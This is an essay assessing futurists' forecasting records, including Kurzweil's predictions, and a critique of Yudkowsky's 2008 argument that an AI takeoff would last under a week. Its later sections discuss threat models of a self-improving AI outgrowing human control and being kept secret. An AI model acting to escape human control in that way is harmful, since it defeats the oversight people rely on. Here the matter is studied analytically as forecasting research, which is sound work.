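Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a crewed expedition in preparation. He also expected people to read documents and books on the screens of their phones. But he thought cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. In 1949, he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted both that people would conquer the common cold and that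 they would probably still be looking for a cure.

Asimov and Clarke together got 53% of their difficult predictions right, but only 45% of the others. Difficult predictions should fail more often than easy ones, as Heinlein's did. Asimov and Clarke may have been better at bold predictions. However, the people who rated difficulty already knew what had happened, and it is hard to call a wrong prediction "prescient", so the difficult group may contain too many successes.

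Arb's data cannot show whether accuracy falls as predictions reach further into the future, because nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead and Karnofsky ignored the few that weren't. Most of the predictions also had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, so it scored some of them against a deadline that the author never set.

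### Karnofsky's reasons for calling the record "fine"

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, thought Clarke fairly solid and considered Heinlein unserious. He had no numerical standard for a good hit rate, so he read the predictions and asked how obvious they would have seemed at the time. He concluded that the three could fairly be called mediocre but not hopeless. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) similarly writes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

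He also accepted the criticism that past forecasters were overconfident, but rejected the criticism often combined with it, that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He considered Kahn and Wiener's 45% a decent hit rate, but thought they had presented their predictions with far too much confidence. Arb did not try to measure how sure the three writers were, so its results don't show how well calibrated they were.

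Karnofsky then argued that modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual remarks, because forecasters survey researchers, weigh arguments on both sides and state probabilities. He thought the possibility they describe is serious enough to deserve attention even if their forecasts are only as good as Asimov's.

This is a sound answer to anyone who claims that people can know nothing about the distant future, but it is less helpful for judging how probable a particular AI forecast is. Clarke's 47% hit rate includes his prediction that the first spacecraft to survey the planets would probably carry no crew, and Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's successes amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting. A forecast that AI will transform the world within decades is much bolder, so Clarke's overall hit rate is a poor guide to it.

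### Luu's criticism of the Arb study

Luu thinks Karnofsky made the record look better than it was. He argues that a near miss is still a miss, and that Karnofsky should have left out only the truly ambiguous predictions. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so the published totals don't show how many there were of each. If all of them counted as misses, Asimov's hit rate would fall from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%.

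Luu also objects to some of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One is only a question about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another is that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity, which would be true whatever happened. A third is that pollution will become more apparent, which only continues a trend people could already see. Luu would not have scored the first two, and he does not count predictions like the third.

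These are fair objections, but Luu concedes that the three writers would still do much better than the futurists he himself scored. Strict scorers also make mistakes. Leech, who worked on the study, recalls often smirking at a claim from the 1950s and then realising it had come true under a different name.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer ran a small test of how much the marks depend on who gives them. He gave a newspaper article by Asimov to o1, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and had it find the predictions and mark them by Arb's rules. It found ten of the fourteen predictions Arb had identified and gave seven of those ten the same mark as Arb. Its marks were generally harsher than Arb's, even after Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring them closer.

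Luu's remaining objection is to Karnofsky's trust in modern methods. One report Karnofsky relies on estimates when AI will transform the world. According to Luu, the probability it gives ranges from 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 to 88% if computing becomes free and unlimited. He thinks the report's estimate of future computing costs came "from thin air", so the calculations built on it add little. Luu is right that stating a probability doesn't make a forecast accurate, but it at least lets readers compare the forecast with the outcome, which Asimov's and Clarke's predictions seldom allow.

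### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who developed the first scanner that could read print in any typeface. He bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the cost and capacity of information technology improve exponentially, because people use each generation of technology to build the next. When one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, engineers find another and the improvement continues.

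Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His accuracy figure of 86% combines the first two groups (127 of 147). He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two, which he thought fair because the book dated its predictions only by decade.

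The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% in an article and cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored that list and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. Adding three more that someone might reasonably count made it 7 of 62, or 11%. The 86% and Luu's scores cover somewhat different predictions, since the Wikipedia list also includes forecasts for 2019 and some from a 1990 book. The list omits at least one notable success, Kurzweil's 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion before the end of the century, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

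But Kurzweil and Luu also disagreed about the same technologies. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009, computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings and pins to thin books. He marked this as essentially correct because there were many book-sized computers and some music players were not much larger than a credit card. Luu graded a shorter version, that people use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and marked it wrong because he thought only the books had come true. Luu required every size on the list to be right, while Kurzweil treated the list as a rough description. Luu's reading is closer to the words, because a range that starts with rings requires some computers as small as a ring.

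Kurzweil also predicted eyeglasses that project images into the eyes. He defended this by pointing out that the American army and a few companies had such devices, and that he had never said they would be common. Luu marked it wrong because pilots already used helmet-mounted displays in 1999. If a few specialised devices are enough to make the prediction correct, it was already true when Kurzweil made it, and so almost worthless as a forecast.

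The third disputed technology is the translating telephone, which Kurzweil expected people to use commonly by 2009. He acknowledged that no such product was on sale until June of that year, but noted that translation apps for smartphones had become popular by December. Luu thought machine translation of speech was hopeless in 2010 and still comically bad in 2022. Kurzweil judged the prediction by whether people could buy the product, and Luu by whether it worked. Since 2024, some ordinary phones have translated calls as people speak, so the prediction was probably about fifteen years early.

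The science journalist John Rennie similarly complained in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that Kurzweil objected to literal readings of his predictions but relied on their exact wording when it helped him. In one chapter of the 1999 book, a fictional interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have eliminated most cancers as major killers. Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that, so readers could remember the advance but could not count it as a failed prediction.

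Rennie also questioned how impressive Kurzweil's successes were. Admirers often praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and services, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers, chat with strangers and buy train tickets.

When a technology improves quickly, a prediction can be wrong by a large factor but only a few years early. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 the best supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. In 2010, the fastest machine was still only about an eighth as fast, and a critic called the prediction "laughably wrong". But IBM was already building one that would reach the target in 2012, three years after Kurzweil's date.

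### The volunteers' assessments

Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied famous predictions about AI, tried to reduce the influence of any single marker by recruiting volunteers. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements. Nine volunteers marked them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false, and a second group on another website did the same. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, whose results appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

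| Who marked which forecasts | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 86% | 12% (partially correct) | 2% |
| First group, for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group, for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Karnofsky rated him between mediocre and fine. Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts did worse than his ten-year ones, partly because he expected so much from virtual reality. He predicted that phone calls in 2019 would have three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

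The way Armstrong counted statements may have raised Kurzweil's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer said he marked the first part false and the second true. Counted as two predictions, the sentence scores 50%, but all the credit comes from predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

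Luu argues that Armstrong's method overstates Kurzweil's accuracy in another way. Armstrong added up all the individual marks, of which 12% were "true". Luu averaged the marks for each statement and rounded the result, which rated only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 "true". But averaging moves scores towards the middle whenever volunteers disagree. It also cuts the share of "false" statements from 52% to about 30% (32 of 105), so it does not show that Kurzweil did worse overall.

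Luu's doubts about the 2009 exercise are more persuasive. The volunteers skipped so many statements that each statement received only about three marks on average, so the results may reflect who happened to mark what. Even so, the two groups were much closer to each other than to Kurzweil.

### How Kurzweil predicted unlimited life expectancy

Kurzweil's 2001 forecast about life expectancy combined a small error in the data with a large one in the reasoning. He wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth. He estimated that by then it was growing by almost half a year every year, and predicted that the annual gain would exceed a full year within ten years.

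If life expectancy rises by more than one year per year, people gain expected years faster than they use them up. A person who could expect to live another 40 years in 2011 could still expect at least 40 more in 2012. Kurzweil was therefore predicting that life expectancy would in effect become unlimited by 2011.

Luu compared this with the actual figures. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and only 0.1 among the longest-lived Americans. Kurzweil had rounded these numbers up to nearly 0.5.

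To double from half a year to a full year in a decade, the annual gain has to grow by about 7.2% a year (1.072^10 ≈ 2). If we keep that growth rate and change only the starting point, the date moves considerably:

| Annual gain in 2001 | Year in which the gain reaches one year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 years (Kurzweil) | 2011 |
| 0.3 years (world) | 2018 |
| 0.2 years (United States) | 2024 |
| 0.1 years (longest-lived Americans) | 2034 |

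So the rounding alone made the forecast at least seven years too early, but the main problem was that the gains were not accelerating. Luu points out that life expectancy since 1950 had followed roughly a straight line that was beginning to flatten. At a constant 0.2 years per year, the annual gain would never reach one year. The worldwide figure was also misleading, since much of it came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths. Preventing childhood deaths can add decades to the average, but a country that has already prevented most of them cannot repeat the improvement.

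American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the following decade. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he had predicted 15 years earlier.

Kurzweil expected an acceleration because he believed medicine had become an information technology once researchers could read the human genome. The cost of reading DNA did fall exponentially. But patients live longer only if researchers turn that information into treatments that work, and testing those treatments on people still takes years.

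### Big ideas and deep knowledge

Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list so that he could not choose them for their results. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, including O'Neill, had made too few checkable predictions for a reliable percentage.

Luu found that futurists did badly when they applied one or two big ideas to every subject, even when the ideas were correct. In 1998, Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005. Kurzweil and several others assumed that computers would keep getting faster at the historical rate or better, though according to Luu, engineers around 2000 expected serious obstacles, and universities taught this to undergraduates. Luu's finding resembles Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs forecast worse than foxes.

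Pessimists made the same mistake. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu looked informally at pessimistic futurists and thinks they have been no more accurate than optimistic ones.

The Wikipedia list had no accurate forecasters, so Luu picked some from memory to find out what works, which he admits could introduce many biases. He scored nine predictions from 2004 by the software engineer Steve Yegge at about 50%. He also admired internal memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders foresaw how important the web browser would become, though the memos were too vague about dates to score. He thinks Yegge and Microsoft's leaders did well because they knew their field in detail and learned from their mistakes.

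This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Someone who remembers forecasters because they were right will find that they had certain qualities, but will not notice people with the same qualities who were wrong. Luu himself mentions one such person, Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft leader, who had equally good information and said that the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share. Wise found no relationship between expertise in a field and accuracy in predictions made before 1940. Yegge also mostly looked five to ten years ahead, whereas Kurzweil and Kaku often looked ahead twenty years or more. Luu replies that the futurists did badly over short periods too.

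The economist Bryan Caplan, Luu's other example, reported winning all 23 of his public bets. He mostly waits for other people to say something extreme and then bets against it. This is a good way to win bets, but as Luu notes, somebody who forecasts this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan also needed some luck. In 2008, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left on 31 January that year.

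### Feasibility, dates and social effects

Muehlhauser's impression is that futurists are better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive or how it will affect society. This view falls between Karnofsky's and Luu's. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he adds that futurists are poor at telling which feasible inventions will make commercial sense or become popular.

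Arb's figures give this some support. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right in 51% of their predictions about what technology could do (110 of 216), but in only 35% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture (61 of 173). The gap appears in each man's predictions. Too few of the predictions included a date to test what Muehlhauser says about dates.

Engineers could build the eyeglass displays and translating telephones Kurzweil described, but most people did not want the displays, and they had to wait much longer than he expected for good translating telephones. Muehlhauser recommends that forecasters give wide date ranges. If Kurzweil had predicted that translating telephones would become common between 2005 and 2030, he would have been right, and his readers would still have learned something.

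### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. Rennie reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the date highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than a faint idea of how to make a computer pass the test.

In late 2026, the forecast looks very good. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time. The participants judged the best model to be the human 73% of the time. The bet with Kapor has stricter rules, with two-hour interviews, but the expectations of the 2010 sceptics now look unrealistic.

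Kurzweil was mostly wrong about how AI would develop. He expected researchers to build human-level AI after working out how the brain functions, but they trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text and still understand the brain poorly. He also expected computers in 2019 to use carbon nanotubes, but they still used silicon.

The main forecast could still come true despite these errors because it did not depend on them. Any method of building a machine that passes for human would fulfill it, whereas a forecast of human-level AI by 2029 *through* reverse engineering of the brain needs that particular method to succeed.

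Strict marking can hide this difference. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marked this wrong because the prediction required both. Luu's marking was logically correct, but the part about neural networks was the most useful, since they were already in wide use by then and became the basis of the AI systems of the 2020s.

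Kurzweil has said that if a computer passed the test in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics expected it to take centuries. That is reasonable for this forecast, because four years is a small error in a forecast made 27 years ahead, and 2033 is much closer to 2029 than to the critics' dates. His other forecasts don't automatically deserve the same allowance. His errors vary too much for readers to correct his dates by adding a fixed number of years. AI is roughly on his schedule, translating telephones were about fifteen years late, and unlimited life expectancy is no closer than when he predicted it.

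One success does not make Kurzweil's other forecasts for 2029 more credible. In 1999, he also predicted that life expectancy would reach 120 by that year, but in the United States it is still about 79.

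## The 2008 antiprediction about the speed of an AI takeoff

Kurzweil's best forecast was about when AI would reach human level. In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the takeoff, AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky suggested that it might take less than a week. He didn't consider this a bold prediction, because he thought even someone who knew almost nothing about the subject should doubt that a takeoff would last between a week and a century.

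### The debate with Hanson

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts the two exchanged on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better ones and keeps them to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own inventions to invent faster, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, and asked why a small AI project would do any better.

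Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved the minds that designed them, whereas an AI could rewrite its own program. If a constant effort improves an ability y, then dy/dt = m and y grows linearly. If the ability improves itself, then dy/dt = m·y and y grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought a longer chain of improvements feeding into each other would either die out or explode. Steady growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

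A reader, Goetz, objected that this is convincing only if there is no negative feedback anywhere in the process. A simple family of equations suggests that the keyhole may also be wider than Yudkowsky thought. Suppose that dy/dt = y^a and that y starts at 1:

- If a = 0.5, y grows as (1 + t/2)² and reaches 36 at time 10.
- If a = 1, y grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 at time 10.
- If a = 1.5, y becomes infinite at time 2.

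Every value of a from 0 to 1 produces growth that neither stops nor explodes. Even an explosion could be slow, because the equation does not specify the unit of time. If the unit is a decade, the explosive curve takes twenty years.

Hanson also expected economic growth to speed up. He thought history gave reason to watch for a transition lasting several years, some time in the next century, after which the world economy would grow 100 to 1,000 times faster, doubling every week to every month. He put the chance of a single AI suddenly improving itself and taking over the world at less than 1%, but he considered even a 1% risk serious.

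Hanson estimated that an AI that began as unimportant would need to double its capability about sixty times to take over the world. It would have to double every 2.8 hours to do this in a week. Sixty doublings would take between 14 months and five years at the rates Hanson expected for the whole economy. Yudkowsky answered that so much growth in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected an AI to take some number of years to reach a critical point and to grow fastest after that. The length of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on which point is counted as its start.

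### Yudkowsky's methods

Hanson's main criticism of Yudkowsky's method was that it relied on ideas nobody had tested on familiar cases. On 9 December 2008, Yudkowsky responded with *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, which explains how he reasoned about a future with no similar cases to learn from.

Yudkowsky asked whether what he knew allowed each possibility or ruled it out, and tried not to ask what would happen. He expected few outcomes to be certain. This method requires a forecaster to consider several futures, which he thought useful even though imagining anything specific can bias people.

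He also preferred conclusions that several separate arguments supported, and checked whether he could compress each argument into a slogan short enough for a T-shirt. He did not think a slogan was convincing by itself. But if an argument survives a detailed examination and still fits on a T-shirt, it probably doesn't need every detail to be true. He gave three examples for a fast takeoff:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, so what happens when computers do the research?
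- Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, so small improvements in design must bring large gains.
- Human brains are only four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky considered these arguments partly disjunctive, since any one of them might be enough for a fast takeoff. This would make his conclusion a disjunctive antiprediction, one supported by several separate arguments. But two of the three depend on the same comparison with chimpanzees. If each argument has a 30% chance of being right and all three are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one is right. The chance falls to 51% if the two chimpanzee arguments are either both right or both wrong. One reader questioned the link between brain size and power, arguing that bottlenose dolphins have twice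 the brain volume of normal dolphins but aren't massively more powerful.

Yudkowsky ended with three tests of his own confidence. He asked what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it. He asked how worried he was about having to write an excuse if the prediction failed. He also imagined nature answering his clever analysis with "So what?" and asked how indignant he would feel. He would be very indignant if Mars started orbiting the Sun in squares, and somewhat less indignant if banks began to charge negative interest on loans.

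Asking for reasons is good advice, but the other two tests measure only how sure a person feels. Kahn and Wiener might well have passed them with their hundred innovations. The example of negative interest also turned out badly. A reader linked to a newspaper report from the same week and said that rates had already been negative briefly. In 2019, a Danish bank offered mortgages at minus 0.5% interest.

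In a bet with Yudkowsky, an anonymous reader paid him $10, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligent AI without taking care to make it safe and the world did not end. Ignoring interest, the reader gains on average only if the chance of this is more than 1%. The bet is an imperfect measure of Yudkowsky's confidence, partly because he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such an AI.

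### The lottery and the aliens

The man in the Australian lottery had treated winning and not winning as equally likely. Yudkowsky instead counted each possible combination of balls as a separate outcome. If a lottery draws six numbers from 45, there are 8,145,060 combinations, and "not winning" covers all but one of them.

Both men used the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour any of them. They disagreed about what counts as an alternative. LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, describes the man's mistake as "privileging the hypothesis" because he singled out one possibility without evidence to distinguish it from the others.

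An early version of LessWrong's page on "antiprediction" defined the term as confidence that an event will not happen, according to the page's revision history. A later editor called that opening sentence completely wrong, and the page now defines an antiprediction as a startling statement that stays close to a maximum-entropy prior, the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. Under this definition, confidence in an antiprediction comes from how little anyone knows. Newcomb's denial that people could fly with existing means therefore doesn't qualify, because he based it on what he thought he knew about weight and lift.

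The early version also advised people to believe that winning the lottery is impossible rather than likely, since the probability is very low. This does little harm to someone deciding whether to buy a ticket, but it would be bad advice about a disaster with a 1% chance of happening.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to aliens. Television aliens usually have two arms, two legs and a human face, but such bodies are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. "They won't look like humans" is therefore an antiprediction, and so is "they won't have a sense of humour". The second sounds oddly specific only because every person we know has a sense of humour.

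Carl Shulman, who had also contributed guest posts to the debate, replied that useful traits are likely to appear repeatedly, and that humans probably have many of them. Rhyme, for example, makes poems easier to remember for any creature whose memory links similar-sounding words, so it may not be unique to humans. Another reader answered that there are probably many ways to solve the problems humour solves, and that a solitary creature might have no use for humour.

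Shulman's point weakens the comparison with a lottery, because natural selection favours useful traits, whereas a lottery picks combinations at random. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved similar eyes independently. The claim about humour may still be right, but nobody can work out its probability by counting conceivable minds. As another reader observed, listing the attributes a mind could have does not show which combinations are physically possible.

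### From processor steps to "less than a week"

Yudkowsky begins his argument about the takeoff by observing that a week is not inherently short. It contains about 10^49 Planck times. A Planck time is about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, and physicists often treat it as the shortest meaningful interval. Human timescales have no special place on the scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe.

He then counted the steps that a processor can carry out one after another. A 2 GHz processor performs 2 × 10^9 steps per second, so:

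- 10^15 steps take 500,000 seconds, or about six days.
- 10^19 steps take 5 billion seconds, or about 158 years.

Yudkowsky argued that if an AI rapidly improves itself at all, it is likely to need either fewer than 10^15 steps or more than 10^19, because the range between "isn't all that wide a target". He equated these roughly with less than a week and more than a century. An AI on the slower path would lose to one on a faster path, he argued, which leaves less than a week. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument and offered it mainly as an example of how a nearly uninformed guess can sound startling.

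The calculation of the times is correct, but whether the target is narrow depends on how one spreads the probability. Suppose that someone spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the time, so that every tenfold range gets the same share. If the shortest possible takeoff is S and the longest is L, the probability of a takeoff lasting between a and b is:

log(b/a) / log(L/S)

A century is about 5,200 times as long as a week, which is 3.7 powers of ten. The age of the universe is 60.9 powers of ten longer than the Planck time. The interval from a week to a century therefore gets 3.7/60.9, or about 6%. Other ways of spreading the probability produce very different results:

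| How the probability is spread | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly in logarithm, Planck time to age of the universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Evenly in logarithm, one second to 10,000 years | 50% | 32% | 17% |
| Evenly in logarithm, one day to 1,000 years | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Evenly in time, 0 to 200 years | 0.01% | 50% | 50% |

The Planck scale is a particularly poor choice for this question. A 2 GHz processor takes half a nanosecond to complete one step, and someone who uses the widest range assigns a 56% probability to takeoffs that finish in less time than that. If they exclude these cases, the probability of a takeoff lasting between a week and a century rises from 6% to 14%. Every further fact about durations, such as the time needed to train an AI or build a computer chip, is a reason to change the range again.

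The claim that faster AIs will overtake slower ones also depends on the prior. Suppose several AIs take off and their takeoff times are independent. If each has a 50% chance of taking less than a week, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three AIs will. But if the times are spread evenly over 0 to 200 years, there is only a 1% chance that even one of a hundred AIs will take less than a week. The fastest of the hundred would take about two years on average, which is inside the interval that Yudkowsky called unlikely.

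### Why the scale carries the conclusion

Philosophers have known about this problem since the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates it with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is no longer than half a foot depends on whether we treat all lengths, all face areas, or all volumes as equally likely. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. If all areas are, it is 1/4, because a cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot. If all volumes are, it is 1/8, because the same cube has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot.

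The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle's edge. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it passes through a random point on a radius at a right angle to that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

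A takeoff can be described by its speed as well as its duration. Suppose it must last at least a day, and every speed from zero to one takeoff per day is equally likely. The probability that it lasts more than a week is then about 14%, because its speed would have to be below one-seventh of the maximum. If instead every duration from one day to 200 years is equally likely, the same probability is more than 99.9%. A person who knows nothing about takeoffs has no obvious reason to prefer either description.

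One defence of the logarithmic scale comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proposed that equivalent versions of a problem should have the same answer. If a person has no idea of the order of magnitude, it should not matter whether they measure in seconds or years. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the time meets this condition. But someone who does this without limits divides the probability among infinitely many tenfold ranges, so each range gets zero probability. They must therefore choose a shortest and a longest time, and the table shows how much the probabilities depend on that choice.

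Jaynes's approach does not always settle Bertrand's problem either. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that the answer still depends on how one selects the chord.

A maximum-entropy prior is the probability distribution with the highest entropy consistent with what the forecaster knows. For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. With three outcomes and no other information, it is highest when each has a probability of 1/3. For a continuous quantity such as time, the result also depends on the scale, so mathematics alone does not determine the correct distribution. Suppose a forecaster measures time in years and knows only that the average takeoff would last ten years. The maximum-entropy prior then gives the interval from a week to a century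 a probability of 99.8%, which implies the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion.

The problem can occur even if there are only a few possibilities. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we label the particles, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, which gives a probability of 1/2. If the particles are indistinguishable, there are only three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, photons follow the second rule and electrons the third, while no known particles follow the first. Physicists had to learn this from experience, because the principle of indifference doesn't specify which arrangements to count.

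### What Hanson and the readers objected to

Hanson compared himself to a woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He accepted that evolution had probably left room for much better designs for minds. But the number of Planck times in a week is not evidence of how easy those improvements are to find. If a project found twenty deep insights and each doubled its AI's effectiveness, the AI would be about a million times (2^20) more effective, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

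A later reader correctly pointed out that the antiprediction supports only the claim that a takeoff will last less than a week *or* more than a century, and that choosing "less than a week" requires further evidence. Yudkowsky's post supports that choice with the brief claim that faster AIs will overtake slower ones.

Another reader, Phil, complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that a rapid takeoff was possible and implying that this proved it inevitable. Phil thought that other outcomes were possible, and that progress towards the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale. Yudkowsky's arguments did not rule this out, because an AI could improve slowly for decades with human help and then very quickly on its own.

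Asking which futures are permitted makes it easier to mistake a possible future for a likely one, because the method does not measure how likely each future is. A forecaster who shows that a one-week takeoff breaks no known law has shown only that its probability is above zero.

Two days after his post, Yudkowsky wrote that his main argument did not require a takeoff as short as a week, and that two years would do. At 2 GHz, two years is about 10^17 steps, which on a logarithmic scale is the middle of the range from 10^15 to 10^19 that he had called an unlikely target. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. His broader worry about a single AI outgrowing human control therefore does not depend on the antiprediction being right.

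### The excluded interval and AI up to late 2026

No AI has improved itself from below human ability to far above it within a week. Whether this counts against the antiprediction depends on what one measures.

Computers took thirty years to go from beating amateurs at chess in 1967 to beating the world champion in 1997. In 2017, the company DeepMind trained a program, AlphaZero, that started with only the rules of chess and overtook one of the best existing chess programs in about four hours. Thirty years is inside the interval Yudkowsky excluded, and four hours is outside it. But the four hours don't include the years AlphaZero's designers spent working out how to build it, and the program did not redesign itself.

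General AI has also improved over years. In 2019, the best language models often became incoherent within a page. By late 2026, they could do much of a professional programmer's work and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. If this is the start of a takeoff, the antiprediction would be wrong, because the takeoff has already lasted much longer than a week and few people expect it to last more than a century. Yudkowsky could answer that a takeoff starts only when an AI improves itself without human help, in which case his claim is still untested.

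His list of permitted and prohibited futures is easier to check. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it from a post of 3 December 2008:

| Possible path | Yudkowsky's view in 2008 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with little insight but great speed improves itself, comes to understand intelligence and then explodes | Permitted, and the main danger | Has not happened |
| Researchers push an AI that cannot improve itself smoothly up to average human ability | Permitted but unlikely | Close to what happened |
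| Such an AI passes the smartest humans and keeps improving smoothly, with no explosion | Prohibited | True of some skills, undecided overall |
| Many specialised AIs trade skills and improve together, though none is better all round than a person | Prohibited | Has not happened in this form |

Yudkowsky had said that the second path would count against him to some degree, and that it would require an AI that either already used huge amounts of hardware or benefited little from more. The AI of the 2020s met that condition, since companies trained it in enormous data centres.

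Yudkowsky deserves credit for doubting the fourth path, his summary of what Hanson expected from AI. He thought that a machine able to replace a human researcher in one field would also be able to learn many other jobs. The leading language models are general in this way, since the same model can write programs, translate and answer medical questions.

Hanson has been more accurate so far about how many projects would be near the front, since several companies have models of similar ability. But he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's position less relevant. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over as the main defender of a gradual takeoff, with a 2018 essay that revised some of Hanson's arguments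 and added new ones.

The prohibited third path will probably provide the best test. Yudkowsky expected the fastest growth to begin once an AI was able to do AI research, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. If they surpass the best human researchers and progress still continues smoothly for many years, his analysis will have failed by its own standard. (Forecasters now base estimates of a takeoff's length on measurements of such research.)

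### When an antiprediction is sound

An antiprediction is sound when people can count the alternatives and nothing favours the one that attracts attention. A lottery meets both conditions. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that the principle of indifference works if one applies it at the level where the random selection occurs. A lottery machine selects balls, so the right things to count are the combinations of balls, not the two outcomes "win" and "not win".

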